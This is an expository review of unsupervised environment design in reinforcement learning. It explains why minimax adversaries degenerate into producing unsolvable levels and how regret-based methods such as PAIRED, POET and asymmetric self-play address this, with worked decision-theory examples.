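# Degenerate adversaries in unsupervised environment design, and regret-based fixes

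## Training an agent on generated levels

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods for training artificial agents in which a program, rather than a person, chooses the situations the agent practises on. The designer supplies a simulator with some features left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze or the bends in a racetrack. A level is one full setting of those features. The teacher (called the adversary or the generator in some papers) is the program that generates or selects levels, and the student is the agent that trains on them. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem and gave its usual formal statement in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*.

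A teacher needs an objective to maximize in training or search. Rewarding it for the student's failure can produce hard levels that may be good practice, but it can also produce impossible ones, such as a maze whose goal is behind solid wall, which teach the student nothing. The usual remedy is to reward the teacher for regret, the gap between the best score anyone could get on a level and the student's score. Impossible levels then earn no reward. This approach has other problems, many of them because regret is very hard to measure.

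### Reinforcement learning, and why a few levels are not enough

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number the designer has tied to the task. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over one attempt, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. Many algorithms also train a value function, which predicts from the current situation how much return the agent will still collect if it follows its policy. This prediction is often wrong, and several UED methods use the size of the error to decide which levels the agent should practice more.

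An agent can get a high return on its training levels without learning the task. A policy that has memorised routes through ten mazes scores as well on them as one that can find its way around, but testing both on a new maze reveals the difference. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured the gap between performance on training mazes and new ones, using randomly generated mazes. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap nearly closed only at 64,000 training mazes (98.6% against 97.7%). *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern across 16 video games, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels in that study did well in training but learned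 almost nothing about levels in general.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for overfitting to training levels. A small set of training levels is compatible with many different rules for what works, and on a new level the agent cannot tell which rule holds. The unknown rule acts like a hidden part of the environment, so even a fully observable task becomes partially observable. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) still names overfitting to a finite set of environments as a core challenge of the field. The standard test for overfitting is zero-shot transfer, which means running the trained policy, without further training, on levels that were not used in training.

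A program can generate as many random levels as anyone wants, but choosing which ones to train on is harder. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The designer can easily specify that objects have positions and may lie on top of one another, but not how often each arrangement occurs. Listing every awkward case by hand would take a long time and still miss some. Early evidence also suggested that the choice should depend on the learner. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018) got better performance from less data by adjusting the difficulty of levels to how well the agent was doing.

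A person could make these adjustments, given some measure of difficulty. Liu and Chen think this is often feasible because many simulators have an obvious ordering from easy to hard, such as adding one more obstacle or raising one parameter a little. UED is for designers who have no such ordering or don't trust the one they have.

### The underspecified environment

The standard mathematical description of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

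- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- an observation function, which fixes what the agent sees in each state;
- a reward function and a discount factor.

Dennis and colleagues add to a POMDP a set Θ of free parameters that the transition function takes as input, and call the result an underspecified POMDP. A level is formally the ordinary POMDP you get by choosing a value θ from Θ.

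The main example is a maze on a 15 by 15 grid, with a border of wall that leaves 13 × 13 = 169 tiles free. The teacher places the student's starting point, then the goal, and then has 50 turns to place walls. Placing a wall on an occupied tile does nothing, so the teacher can add fewer than 50 walls. These choices make up θ and allow more than 10⁴⁷ different mazes. The student sees only a 5 by 5 patch of tiles and the direction it is facing, not θ, so it has to explore. If it reaches the goal at step M, with a limit of T steps, it receives 1 − 0.9 × (M/T), which is nearly 1 for a quick success and 0.1 for a success on the last step. It receives 0 if it fails.

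This definition doesn't require levels to be solvable. The teacher has 50 walls to place, and four are enough to seal off a goal in the middle of the grid, or two if the goal is in a corner.

Other simulators have different free parameters. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) gives grid size as an example. The original definition also lets parameters change from one time step to the next, which covers a teacher that shoves a simulated robot as it walks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) goes furthest of these, using a language model to write each level as a Python program that sets the layout, combat rules and goal. A level has the same formal role in all of these cases.

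### Three objectives for a teacher

Mitsides and colleagues describe UED as a game: the student maximises its return, and the teacher picks levels that maximise a payoff of its own. Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ. The simplest payoff is a constant:

payoff(π, θ) = C

If the teacher gets the same reward for every level, it might as well draw levels at random, which is called domain randomization. The advantage is that the teacher can't exploit its reward, but this method doesn't adapt the levels to the student. Random levels also tend to lack structure. Blocks scattered over a grid rarely form the long corridors and dead ends typical of mazes, so the student gets little practice at them.

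A minimax teacher gets the student's return with the sign reversed:

payoff(π, θ) = −U(π, θ)

Researchers in robust control had long used objectives of this kind to prepare a controller for the worst conditions. This approach works acceptably when someone has limited how bad conditions can get, but nobody has set such a limit in the maze.

For regret, let Best(θ) be the highest expected return that any policy can reach on level θ. Then

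payoff(π, θ) = Regret(π, θ) = Best(θ) − U(π, θ)

Some invented levels show how the last two objectives differ. Take a limit of 250 steps and ignore discounting.

| Level | Best return | Student's return | Minimax payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sealed off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal 10 steps away, student takes 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Goal 25 steps away, student takes 125 | 0.91 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.36 |
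| Goal 25 steps away, student never finds it | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

A minimax adversary gets the same reward for a sealed maze as for a solvable maze that the student fails. This hardly matters while the student is a beginner. As the student improves, the reward for the solvable maze falls while the reward for the sealed one stays at the maximum, so the adversary has a growing incentive to generate impossible levels. Regret is zero on the sealed maze from the start and on the solvable maze once the student has mastered it, so an adversary that maximises regret gets its highest reward from a level where the student still has something to learn.

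Best(θ) refers to the policy that does best on level θ, which may be useless on every other level (such as "walk nine steps, turn left, walk sixteen"). But the student must use a single policy for all levels.

All three objectives have older relatives in the theory of decisions under ignorance, where someone must choose without knowing the odds. Dennis and colleagues match domain randomization to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason (treat all outcomes as equally likely), the minimax teacher to Wald's maximin rule (choose the option with the best worst case), and regret to Savage's rule of minimax regret, from 1951. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, illustrates regret with an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. Each entry below gives the profit in dollars and, in brackets, how far it falls short of the best order for that weather:

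| Weather | Small order | Medium order | Large order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 250 (0) | 200 (50) | 100 (150) |
| Warm | 200 (300) | 500 (0) | 300 (200) |
| Hot | 150 (600) | 500 (250) | 750 (0) |

The medium order has the highest average, 400, when the weather odds are equal, and the best worst case, 200. Under Savage's rule, however, the large order is better because its maximum regret is lower. On a hot day, the medium order earns 250 less than the large one would have, while the large order never earns more than 200 less than the best choice for the day.

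Wald's maximin rule can choose very badly. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two levels. The first policy scores 0 on both levels, while the second scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks the first policy because its worst score is one point higher.

### What happens when both sides play well

The teacher's choice of level fixes Best(θ), and the student cannot affect it. Raising its return on a level is therefore the same thing, for the student, as lowering its regret there. That makes the whole arrangement a two-player game:

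min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. When a student plays against a teacher that maximises true regret, the student's strategy at a Nash equilibrium is a minimax regret policy.

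*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that, at equilibrium, the student can solve every solvable level, provided the rewards meet certain conditions. This guarantee makes the approach attractive. Dennis and colleagues, who proved the underlying theorem, require the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure to be wider than both the spread among successes and the spread among failures. They also assume that a single policy can succeed on every solvable level.

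The maze reward, taken literally, does not satisfy the first of those conditions. Successes earn from 0.1 to nearly 1 and failure earns 0, so the spread among successes is about 0.9, while the gap between failure and the lowest success is only 0.1. A minimax regret policy for the maze still keeps its worst shortfall as small as possible, but the theorem does not guarantee that it reaches every reachable goal. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may fail to converge.

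Regret is also hard to compute exactly, because it requires Best(θ), and so in general the optimal policy for each level, which is unknown. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls exact regret generally intractable for this reason. The grid maze is an exception because a shortest-path search finds the best route, but a racetrack with realistic steering has no comparably simple method. Working methods therefore reward the teacher for an estimate of regret. Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED uses a second agent's score in place of the best achievable score, and other methods compute the estimate from the student's own play.

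### Degenerate teachers

Jiang uses "degeneracy" for a minimax teacher that satisfies its objective by proposing only impossible levels. More broadly, a teacher is degenerate when it scores well on its own objective with levels from which the student learns nothing useful. The fault lies in the objective, or in the estimate used in its place, rather than in poor training, so a stronger optimiser would only make the teacher degenerate sooner.

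Useless levels come in two basic forms, unsolvable and trivial. On an unsolvable level, the student gets the same return whatever it does, so the reward doesn't show which actions were better. On a trivial level, the student already performs optimally, so more practice changes little. Exact regret is zero in both cases, so a teacher that maximised it would choose neither kind as long as the student was still suboptimal on some solvable level.

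Estimated regret is less safe than true regret. Jiang notes that if a second agent's score is used in place of the best achievable score, the game can reach an equilibrium where the teacher proposes a single level that both agents already solve perfectly, though he thinks random differences between the agents and noise in the design process seem to prevent this in practice. According to Samvelyan, a poor estimate can favour levels on which the student did badly only by chance, and can miss levels the student would have learned from.

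## A minimax teacher that builds unsolvable mazes

Methods that estimate regret go wrong when the estimate is poor. A minimax teacher has almost nothing to estimate, because its reward is the negative of the student's return, which the simulator outputs after every attempt. Better measurement doesn't help, since the problem is the objective itself.

### Why sealing off the goal pays

As the student improves, a minimax teacher gets less reward for solvable mazes but still gets the maximum for sealed ones. The teacher, like the student, learns by trial and error, so it gradually shifts towards building sealed mazes.

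The student could pull the pair out of this by changing its behaviour, but a sealed maze gives it no reason to. Dennis and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Methods of this kind make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. Leaving out refinements, each action a that the student takes after observation o changes the network's weights in proportion to

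(R − V) × ∇ log π(a | o)

Here R is the return that followed, V is the value function's prediction of it, and the last term is the change in weights that would make the action more likely. In a sealed maze, R is always 0. Once V also predicts 0, the product is 0 for every action and the weights stop changing. Before that, V's error is the same whichever action the student picks, so the updates change the weights without favouring any action.

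Once the teacher builds only unsolvable mazes, it has the highest reward available, and the student earns nothing no matter what it does. Neither can gain by changing its policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium for any student policy, even walking in circles. Every policy has a worst-case return of 0 across all levels, so every policy is minimax-optimal, and solving the minimax game does not guarantee a competent student.

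*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) makes the same point with a self-driving car. If the adversary can choose an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed, the car loses its grip whatever the policy does. A policy that trains only on such cases doesn't learn to drive in good weather either. In *PAIRED*, a blog post about the maze work, Jaques and Dennis (2021) write that the minimax adversary has succeeded at its task, but the agent has had no opportunity to learn.

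Impossible levels harm training even when the teacher gains nothing from them. Dennis and colleagues tried a second way of building mazes, in which the teacher goes through the 169 tiles in order and places the start, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. The mazes that students trained this way could solve had an average route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the usual method. The researchers suspect that a new teacher, which still chooses at random, builds mostly impossible mazes this way, so the student learns nothing and a teacher trained to maximize regret gets no signal. They advise designers to make sure that a teacher's random choices can produce solvable levels.

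### Wald's rule on two policies and two levels

Wald's maximin rule, which he set out in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), picks the policy that achieves

max over π of min over θ of U(π, θ)

A minimax teacher supplies the inner minimum, so a student that plays perfectly against it follows Wald's rule. The example from Dennis and colleagues with returns of 0 and 0 against 100 and −1 looks like this with the regrets worked out:

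| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Worst return | Regret on level 1 | Regret on level 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best return is 100 on level 1 and 0 on level 2. A policy's regret on each level is the best return minus its own. Maximin picks A, but minimax regret picks B because B's largest regret is 1, while A's is 100.

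In this example, returns from 75 to 100 count as success and returns from −1 to 0 as failure. Level 2 is therefore unsolvable, and B succeeds wherever success is possible. Maximin still rejects B because it scores one point lower than A on level 2, where both fail. The size of that difference doesn't matter. If B scored only a hundredth of a point lower than A on level 2 and scored a million on level 1, maximin would still select A. Minimax regret would switch to A only if B scored more than 100 points lower than A on level 2. The theorem about minimax regret and success also applies here, unlike in the maze, because the gap of 75 between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread among successes (25) or failures (1).

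A student trained under a minimax objective can learn, like policy A, to fail with the smallest penalty. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, one of them locked, and a robot that can't see the bowl decides whether to try to fetch it. A failed attempt incurs a penalty, and at every equilibrium the robot never tries.

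They also built a small grid called Lava World, a platform surrounded by lava. The adversary picks the location of a goal that the student can't see. The student loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal, and an attempt lasts at most 20 steps. Stepping into lava ends the attempt and loses the student 15 points, even if the goal is there. The minimax adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time. Searching the platform until time ran out would then lose the student 20 points, so it learned to jump straight into the lava. Domain randomization led to the same behaviour, because most of the possible goal positions were in lava.

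### Minimax in the maze

For the maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues created a minimax baseline by removing the second agent from their own method, so the teacher's reward became the negative of the student's average return. They tuned both versions with the same search over settings, such as the size of the teacher's network and the number of steps the student had to find the goal.

With five random seeds per method, the PAIRED paper tracked the number of walls, the distance from start to goal, and the shortest route's length, both in all mazes and in those the student solved. A maze with no route counted as zero. Students trained by the minimax teacher and by domain randomization ended up solving mazes with routes of about the same length, while PAIRED students solved longer ones. The average route length can't show how many mazes were impossible, because short routes also lower it,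 but the paper does show a minimax maze with an unreachable goal.

The researchers then tested the students on six new layouts, with ten attempts for each seed. Minimax students solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved a hand-designed maze. Domain randomization students solved neither, while PAIRED students solved the labyrinth in 40% of attempts and the maze in 18%. On an easy test, a grid with 50 blocks, minimax students did significantly worse than the others.

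The researchers' choice of settings for this test probably put minimax at a disadvantage. They first narrowed the candidates to those with the highest teacher reward, reasoning that optimisation had worked best there. A minimax teacher gets a high reward when the student keeps failing, so this step favours the most degenerate runs. They then compared a few of the remaining settings on separate validation mazes, which should have reduced the disadvantage. The comparison of solved route lengths is fairer, because they chose the settings that gave the longest solved routes. Minimax did no better than random mazes there either, and I give that result more weight.

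The third baseline drew a teacher and a student for each episode from populations of three. Dennis and colleagues meant it as their closest approximation of POET, an earlier system that evolves obstacle courses together with walking robots. The populations didn't help, and the students again did about as well as students trained on random mazes.

### Minimax on the hopper

Dennis and colleagues also ran an experiment with the hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The adversary added a torque to each of the robot's joints at every time step. Its only input was the time step, so it couldn't react to what the robot was doing. The students first trained for 100 iterations without an adversary. The researchers then raised the cap on the adversary's torque from 0.1 to 1.0 times the robot's own strength over 300 iterations.

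At full strength, the minimax adversary could make the task unsolvable, and the student's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary was equally strong but kept the task feasible. The minimax policy performed poorly when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction.

This is good evidence against leaving a minimax adversary at full strength, but weaker evidence against minimax with a sensible cap, because a run that stopped at half strength might have gone differently.

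### Limits that people set by hand

Earlier researchers knew they had to limit the adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to balance, swim and walk while an adversary pushed at chosen points on their bodies. They reasoned that a wrong value for mass or friction in a simulator acts like an extra force, so a robot that copes with hostile forces should also cope with such errors. They trained the robot and the adversary in turn, keeping one fixed while improving the other, and the adversary's reward at each step was the negative of the robot's.

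The designer sets the maximum force the adversary can apply. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it concentrates practice on worse and worse cases. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task.

With a suitable limit, the method gave a higher average return than ordinary training on all four of the harder tasks, measured over 50 policies per task, even with no adversary present at test time. The best single policies differed less. On a two-legged "half-cheetah", the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444, against 5,093 for the best ordinarily trained one. On a walker, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418, and the other tasks were near ties. The adversarially trained robots also performed better at masses and friction levels that they had not met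 in training.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, put their limit on the student's score. POET keeps up to 20 obstacle courses, each with its own walking robot, and makes new courses by randomly changing the gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness of old ones. A robot earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and a course counts as solved if the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points. The steps for adding a course are:

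1. A course may have offspring once its robot scores 200 or more.
2. POET generates up to 512 altered copies.
3. It tries a robot on each copy and discards those that score below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
4. If too many copies pass, the ones with the lowest scores go in first.

POET also regularly tries robots from one course on the others and keeps any that do better. In a first set of experiments, most with only one type of obstacle, it produced and solved courses that robots trained directly on them failed to solve. On three of these courses, the best of five directly trained robots scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. They had learned to stop in front of obstacles, which avoids the penalty for falling. Three later runs combined gaps, stumps and rough ground, and each took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. In these runs, POET solved hard courses that other robots failed to master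 even when the researchers gradually raised the difficulty to that level.

A course can meet the lower threshold without being solvable, because a robot that walks most of the way and stops at an impassable gap can still score above 50. Such a course would probably produce no offspring and eventually be removed, though, because its robot would struggle to reach the required 200 points and POET removes the oldest courses when it runs out of room.

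This procedure does not reward a generator for making the student's score as low as possible, so Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022) are right about the mechanism when they object in *Watts* that the PAIRED paper "incorrectly casts POET as a minimax algorithm". When too many courses pass, POET prefers the harder ones, but only within the allowed range. The population baseline in the maze experiments had no such range, so its failure is not evidence that POET fails.

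### When every level is solvable

The case against minimax depends on the teacher having unsolvable levels available. Wald's maximin rule does much better without them, as shown by another example that Dennis and colleagues use against domain randomization. One policy scores 75 on each of five levels, where 75 counts as success. Five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Averaging over the levels favours these specialists, at 80 against 75, although each fails on one level. Maximin picks the policy that always succeeds. Minimax regret picks it too, because it is never more than 25 points below the best policy on any level.

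Maximin and minimax regret can favor different policies even when every level is solvable. Suppose the best possible return is 10 on an easy level and 3 on a hard one. Policy P gets 6 on the easy level and 3 on the hard one, while policy Q gets 9 and 2. Maximin picks P because its worst return is 3, compared with 2 for Q. Minimax regret picks Q because it is never more than 1 below the best possible return. If a robot has to keep working in the worst conditions it will meet, there is good reason to prefer P.

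Lanier and colleagues argue for minimax because, in their view, regret suits a designer who wants a broadly capable agent and has no preference among tasks, but doesn't generally select the hardest feasible tasks. Their method keeps the minimax payoff and adds a large penalty whenever the adversary picks an infeasible level, which they define as one where no policy can reach a return of λ. To estimate which levels are feasible, they train a separate agent on each level.

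In Lava World, this method had the best worst-case score over goals outside the lava. Regret training concentrated on those goals, but its worst-case score was lower. On three MuJoCo robots, plain minimax consistently produced conditions too hard to learn from, while regret and domain randomization did well only for some values of λ. These tests measure worst-case return on feasible levels, which is what the new method optimises. The results therefore support using it for that purpose, but they don't show that it trains better agents in general.

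A physical limit on the adversary can serve the same purpose as a penalty. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), the adversary is a second robot arm that obstructs an arm trying to pick up a block. Against the second arm, the adversarially trained arm succeeded in about 50% of attempts, and an arm with ordinary training in about 30%. When the second arm moved at random, the adversarially trained arm did slightly worse than the ordinary one but still succeeded more than 64% of the time.

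### The cost of choosing the limits

A limit that is too tight keeps the student from practising on conditions it will meet later, and one that is too loose lets the adversary go back to impossible levels. Lanier and colleagues think a person can find a good value by trial and error when there is one force to limit, as with a pole balancing on a cart. They doubt that this remains practical when many physical parameters, layouts and events interact. In a warehouse simulator, for instance, someone would have to rule out unreachable shelves and permanently blocked corridors without ruling out awkward but realistic cases.

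Limits also don't carry over well from one task to another. Dharna and colleagues ran POET on mazes, accepting only mazes where the agent scored between 0.1 and 0.9. After 10,000 rounds, it had accepted about one proposed maze in 800 and rejected almost all the others as too hard. The walking robots earn points as they progress, so a middling score is informative. A maze agent that stops just short of the goal, however, gets the same 0 as one that never moves.

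The opposite problem occurred on the original walking task. One robot quickly scored above the upper threshold on flat ground but could barely reach the lower threshold on harder courses, so POET stopped adding difficult courses. Adding randomness to the robot's actions fixed the problem.

Researchers still set such limits by hand. The adversarial methods in *Taming the Adversary* (2026) trained with forces capped at 5 in one setting and 2.5 in another, and the tests included forces beyond those caps. *LiRA* (2024) adjusts the adversary's strength automatically. In its experiments, the disturbance stayed weak while the robot learned the basic dynamics, then grew stronger.

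So and colleagues try to learn which conditions are feasible while they train the policy. In their deterministic simulations, one success proves that a condition is feasible, but a failure may only mean that the policy isn't good enough yet. They therefore train a classifier that gives extra weight to known successes, and use it to focus training on conditions that the policy has not yet handled safely. They also return to conditions that the policy used to handle but now fails. On difficult starting conditions, the resulting policies stayed safe in over 50% more cases than those from the best existing method.

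## PAIRED: paying the teacher for regret

Limits set by hand only work if the designer can tell in advance which levels are impossible. Having an agent complete a task also shows that it is possible. Asymmetric self-play used this idea in 2017, and PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) applies a similar idea to teachers that build whole levels.

### Asymmetric self-play

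*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body in a simulator. Alice goes first and acts until it chooses to stop. If the simulator allows restarts, Bob begins where Alice began and has to reach the state where Alice stopped. If the agent can undo its actions, Bob can instead begin where Alice stopped and has to get back to the start.

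Write t_A for the number of steps Alice took and t_B for the number Bob took. The rewards are

R_A = c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −c × t_B

where c is a scaling constant. The two share a limit of t_max steps, and if Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_max − t_A. Alice's reward for a task that Bob fails is therefore c × max(0, t_max − 2t_A), which is higher for shorter tasks. In one of the test mazes, t_max was 80 and c was 0.1. If Bob fails, a task that took Alice 10 steps earns Alice 6, one that took 30 steps earns 2, and one that took 40 or more earns nothing. The best choice for Alice is the quickest task that Bob can't do.

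In the version with restarts, Alice can't set an impossible task, because Alice has just reached the target state. If the simulator is deterministic, Bob could get there by repeating Alice's actions. The version without restarts gives less protection against impossible tasks, because some states are easy to reach and hard to leave. One test task was to drive a weak car out of a valley. Rolling down is much easier than climbing, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the version with restarts for that task.

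They also argue that, at equilibrium, Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. The argument assumes a deterministic world with finitely many states, policies stored as tables, and starting points that cover every state. If Alice earned a positive reward on some task, Bob would be slower than her on it and could do better by taking the fastest route, so at equilibrium Alice must earn zero. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never sets, she could set it, take the fastest route and earn a positive reward, so this can't be an equilibrium either.

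This guarantee does not hold for neural networks trained in small steps. Alice's reward depends on finding one task that is hard for Bob, and nothing in it encourages variety. When the researchers trained a simulated swimming worm, Alice mostly swam in one direction, so Bob mostly learned to move one way. Even so, in a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, agents that practised in this way learned the target task much faster than agents trained only on that task.

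*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) later used a simpler reward, which Alice gets whenever Bob fails to reach a goal she has reached.

But Alice can only set tasks inside a world that already exists. A teacher that builds mazes doesn't walk through them, so its actions don't show that the goal is reachable. PAIRED therefore splits Alice's job between a teacher network, which sets the task, and an antagonist network, which tries to show that the task is possible.

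### One round of PAIRED

The student and the antagonist have the same network design, and both start with random weights. Dennis and colleagues repeat these steps throughout training:

1. The teacher builds a level.
2. The student and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program computes relative regret, which is the antagonist's return minus the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update adjusts all three networks. The teacher and the antagonist receive the relative regret as their reward, and the student receives the same number with the sign reversed.

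Neither the student nor the antagonist can affect the other's return on a given level. Each one's reward is therefore its own return minus a number it can't control, so both have the same incentive as in ordinary training. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes PAIRED with both agents trained to maximise their own return and only the teacher trained on regret.

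Dennis and colleagues tried both versions. In the regret version, subtracting the other agent's score at the end of an attempt could give an agent a negative reward for reaching the goal, so they spread the deduction over the attempt. At every step, they subtracted the other agent's best return divided by the step limit T. If the other agent's best return is 0.9 and T is 250, the deduction is 0.0036 per step. An agent that reaches the goal at step 50 gets 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and one that never reaches it gets −0.9.

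Students trained on ordinary reward learned to solve longer mazes. The researchers suspect that regret is too noisy, because the other agent's score varies for reasons that an agent can't observe. But the settings that did best on their validation mazes trained both agents on regret, so they used that version for the transfer tests. The paper's two main maze results, on the growing length of solved mazes and on transfer to new ones, therefore come from different versions of PAIRED.

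### Estimating regret from a few attempts

To compute the teacher's reward, Dennis and colleagues take the antagonist's best attempt and the student's average:

regret ≈ max over antagonist's attempts of U − mean over student's attempts of U

Suppose the antagonist's four attempts return 0, 0.88, 0 and 0.91, and the student's four return 0, 0, 0.60 and 0. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the student's average, which is 0.91 − 0.15 = 0.76. Using the antagonist's average instead would give about 0.30.

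Treating the two agents differently makes sense because true regret compares the student with the best achievable return, and a single successful attempt is enough to show that a return is achievable. Suppose both agents reach the goal in half of their attempts, earning 0.9 when they succeed and 0 when they fail, and no policy can earn more than 0.9. The student's true regret is then 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, which the estimate matches, while a comparison of the two agents' averages would give zero.

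In a deterministic maze, the antagonist's best attempt can't beat the best achievable return, so the regret estimate can't be too high, apart from chance variation in the student's average. It is too low whenever the antagonist hasn't found the best route, and it can be negative if the student does better than the antagonist. The researchers tried replacing negative values with zero, which was part of their best settings for both maze experiments.

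### Why the easiest failure can earn the most

The invented levels below use the maze reward from earlier, with a limit of 250 steps and no discounting. The student at first fails every level, and later learns to take the shortest route to nearby goals.

| Level | Antagonist's best return | Student's mean at first | Regret at first | Student's mean later | Regret later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
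| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal 10 steps away | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Goal 60 steps away | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

The teacher gets no reward for the sealed maze because the antagonist fails too. Among the solvable mazes, the short one gives the teacher more reward at first because the antagonist finishes it sooner and gets a higher return. Once the student has mastered it, the teacher has to build longer mazes to get any reward. Jaques and Dennis explain why the easier maze gives more reward at first by considering a perfect antagonist and a student that always scores zero. Regret then equals the best possible return, which is highest on the easiest level.

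The argument requires faster solutions to receive more reward. If every success received exactly 1, the teacher would receive the same reward for both solvable mazes and have no reason to start with the short one. Discounting can make faster solutions worth more. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Dennis and colleagues used, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.95 after 10 steps and 0.74 after 60.

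The teacher can also move on before the student reliably solves a maze. If the student solves the short maze in half its attempts, regret there is 0.48, and the long maze, which the student never solves, yields more. The teacher has no reason to build mazes that are too hard for the antagonist. A solvable maze that neither agent ever finishes yields zero regret, as a sealed one does, so the antagonist's ability limits how difficult the levels become.

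### Savage's rule

Savage proposed minimax regret in a review of Wald's 1950 book, as *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) recounts. He called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and objected that it can lead someone to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) illustrates this with a clinical trial of two treatments. In the worst case neither treatment ever works, so every way of using the trial data has the same worst result and maximin gives no reason to look at the data. In common trials with balanced groups, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment that did better. Maximin has the same problem in the maze, where all policies tie on a sealed level.

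Manski adds that the two rules agree when the best achievable result is the same in every state of the world. In UED, if every level had the same best return, regret would be a constant minus the student's return, so a regret teacher would rank levels exactly as a minimax teacher does.

Minimax regret has a peculiarity of its own, which the statistician Herman Chernoff criticised in 1954: adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options is best. Here is an invented case with two levels:

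| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Largest regret if only K and L exist | Largest regret if M exists too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| L | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| M | 0 | 12 | | 10 |

Without M, the rule picks K. Adding M raises the best return on level 2 from 7 to 12. K falls far short of that, so the rule picks L instead. Chernoff thought no reasonable rule should behave like this.

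Manski replies that what matters is whether such a switch makes anyone worse off. He points out that if minimax regret picks a single option, that option is never dominated. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines an option as dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in some. I find Manski's reply convincing as a defence of the rule, since K and L are both defensible choices. But the example matters for PAIRED, which measures the student's regret against the antagonist's performance. A different antagonist changes the regrets, and so may change which student has the smallest maximum regret.

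### Theorem 1: success wherever success is possible

Dennis and colleagues prove two main theorems. Theorem 1 is about the minimax regret rule itself and says nothing about training. Suppose that every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and that every success is higher than every failure. Write C = S_min − F_max for the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The theorem has three conditions:

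- S_max − S_min < C, so successes differ from one another by less than the gap;
- F_max − F_min < C, so failures do too;
- a single policy π* succeeds on every solvable level.

Under these conditions, every minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level.

The proof first bounds the regret of π*. On a solvable level, π* succeeds, so its regret is at most S_max − S_min, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level, every policy fails, so the regret of π* is at most F_max − F_min, which is also less than C. The maximum regret of π* is therefore below C, so the maximum regret of a minimax regret policy must be below C too. But a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least S_min − F_max = C there, so it can't be a minimax regret policy.

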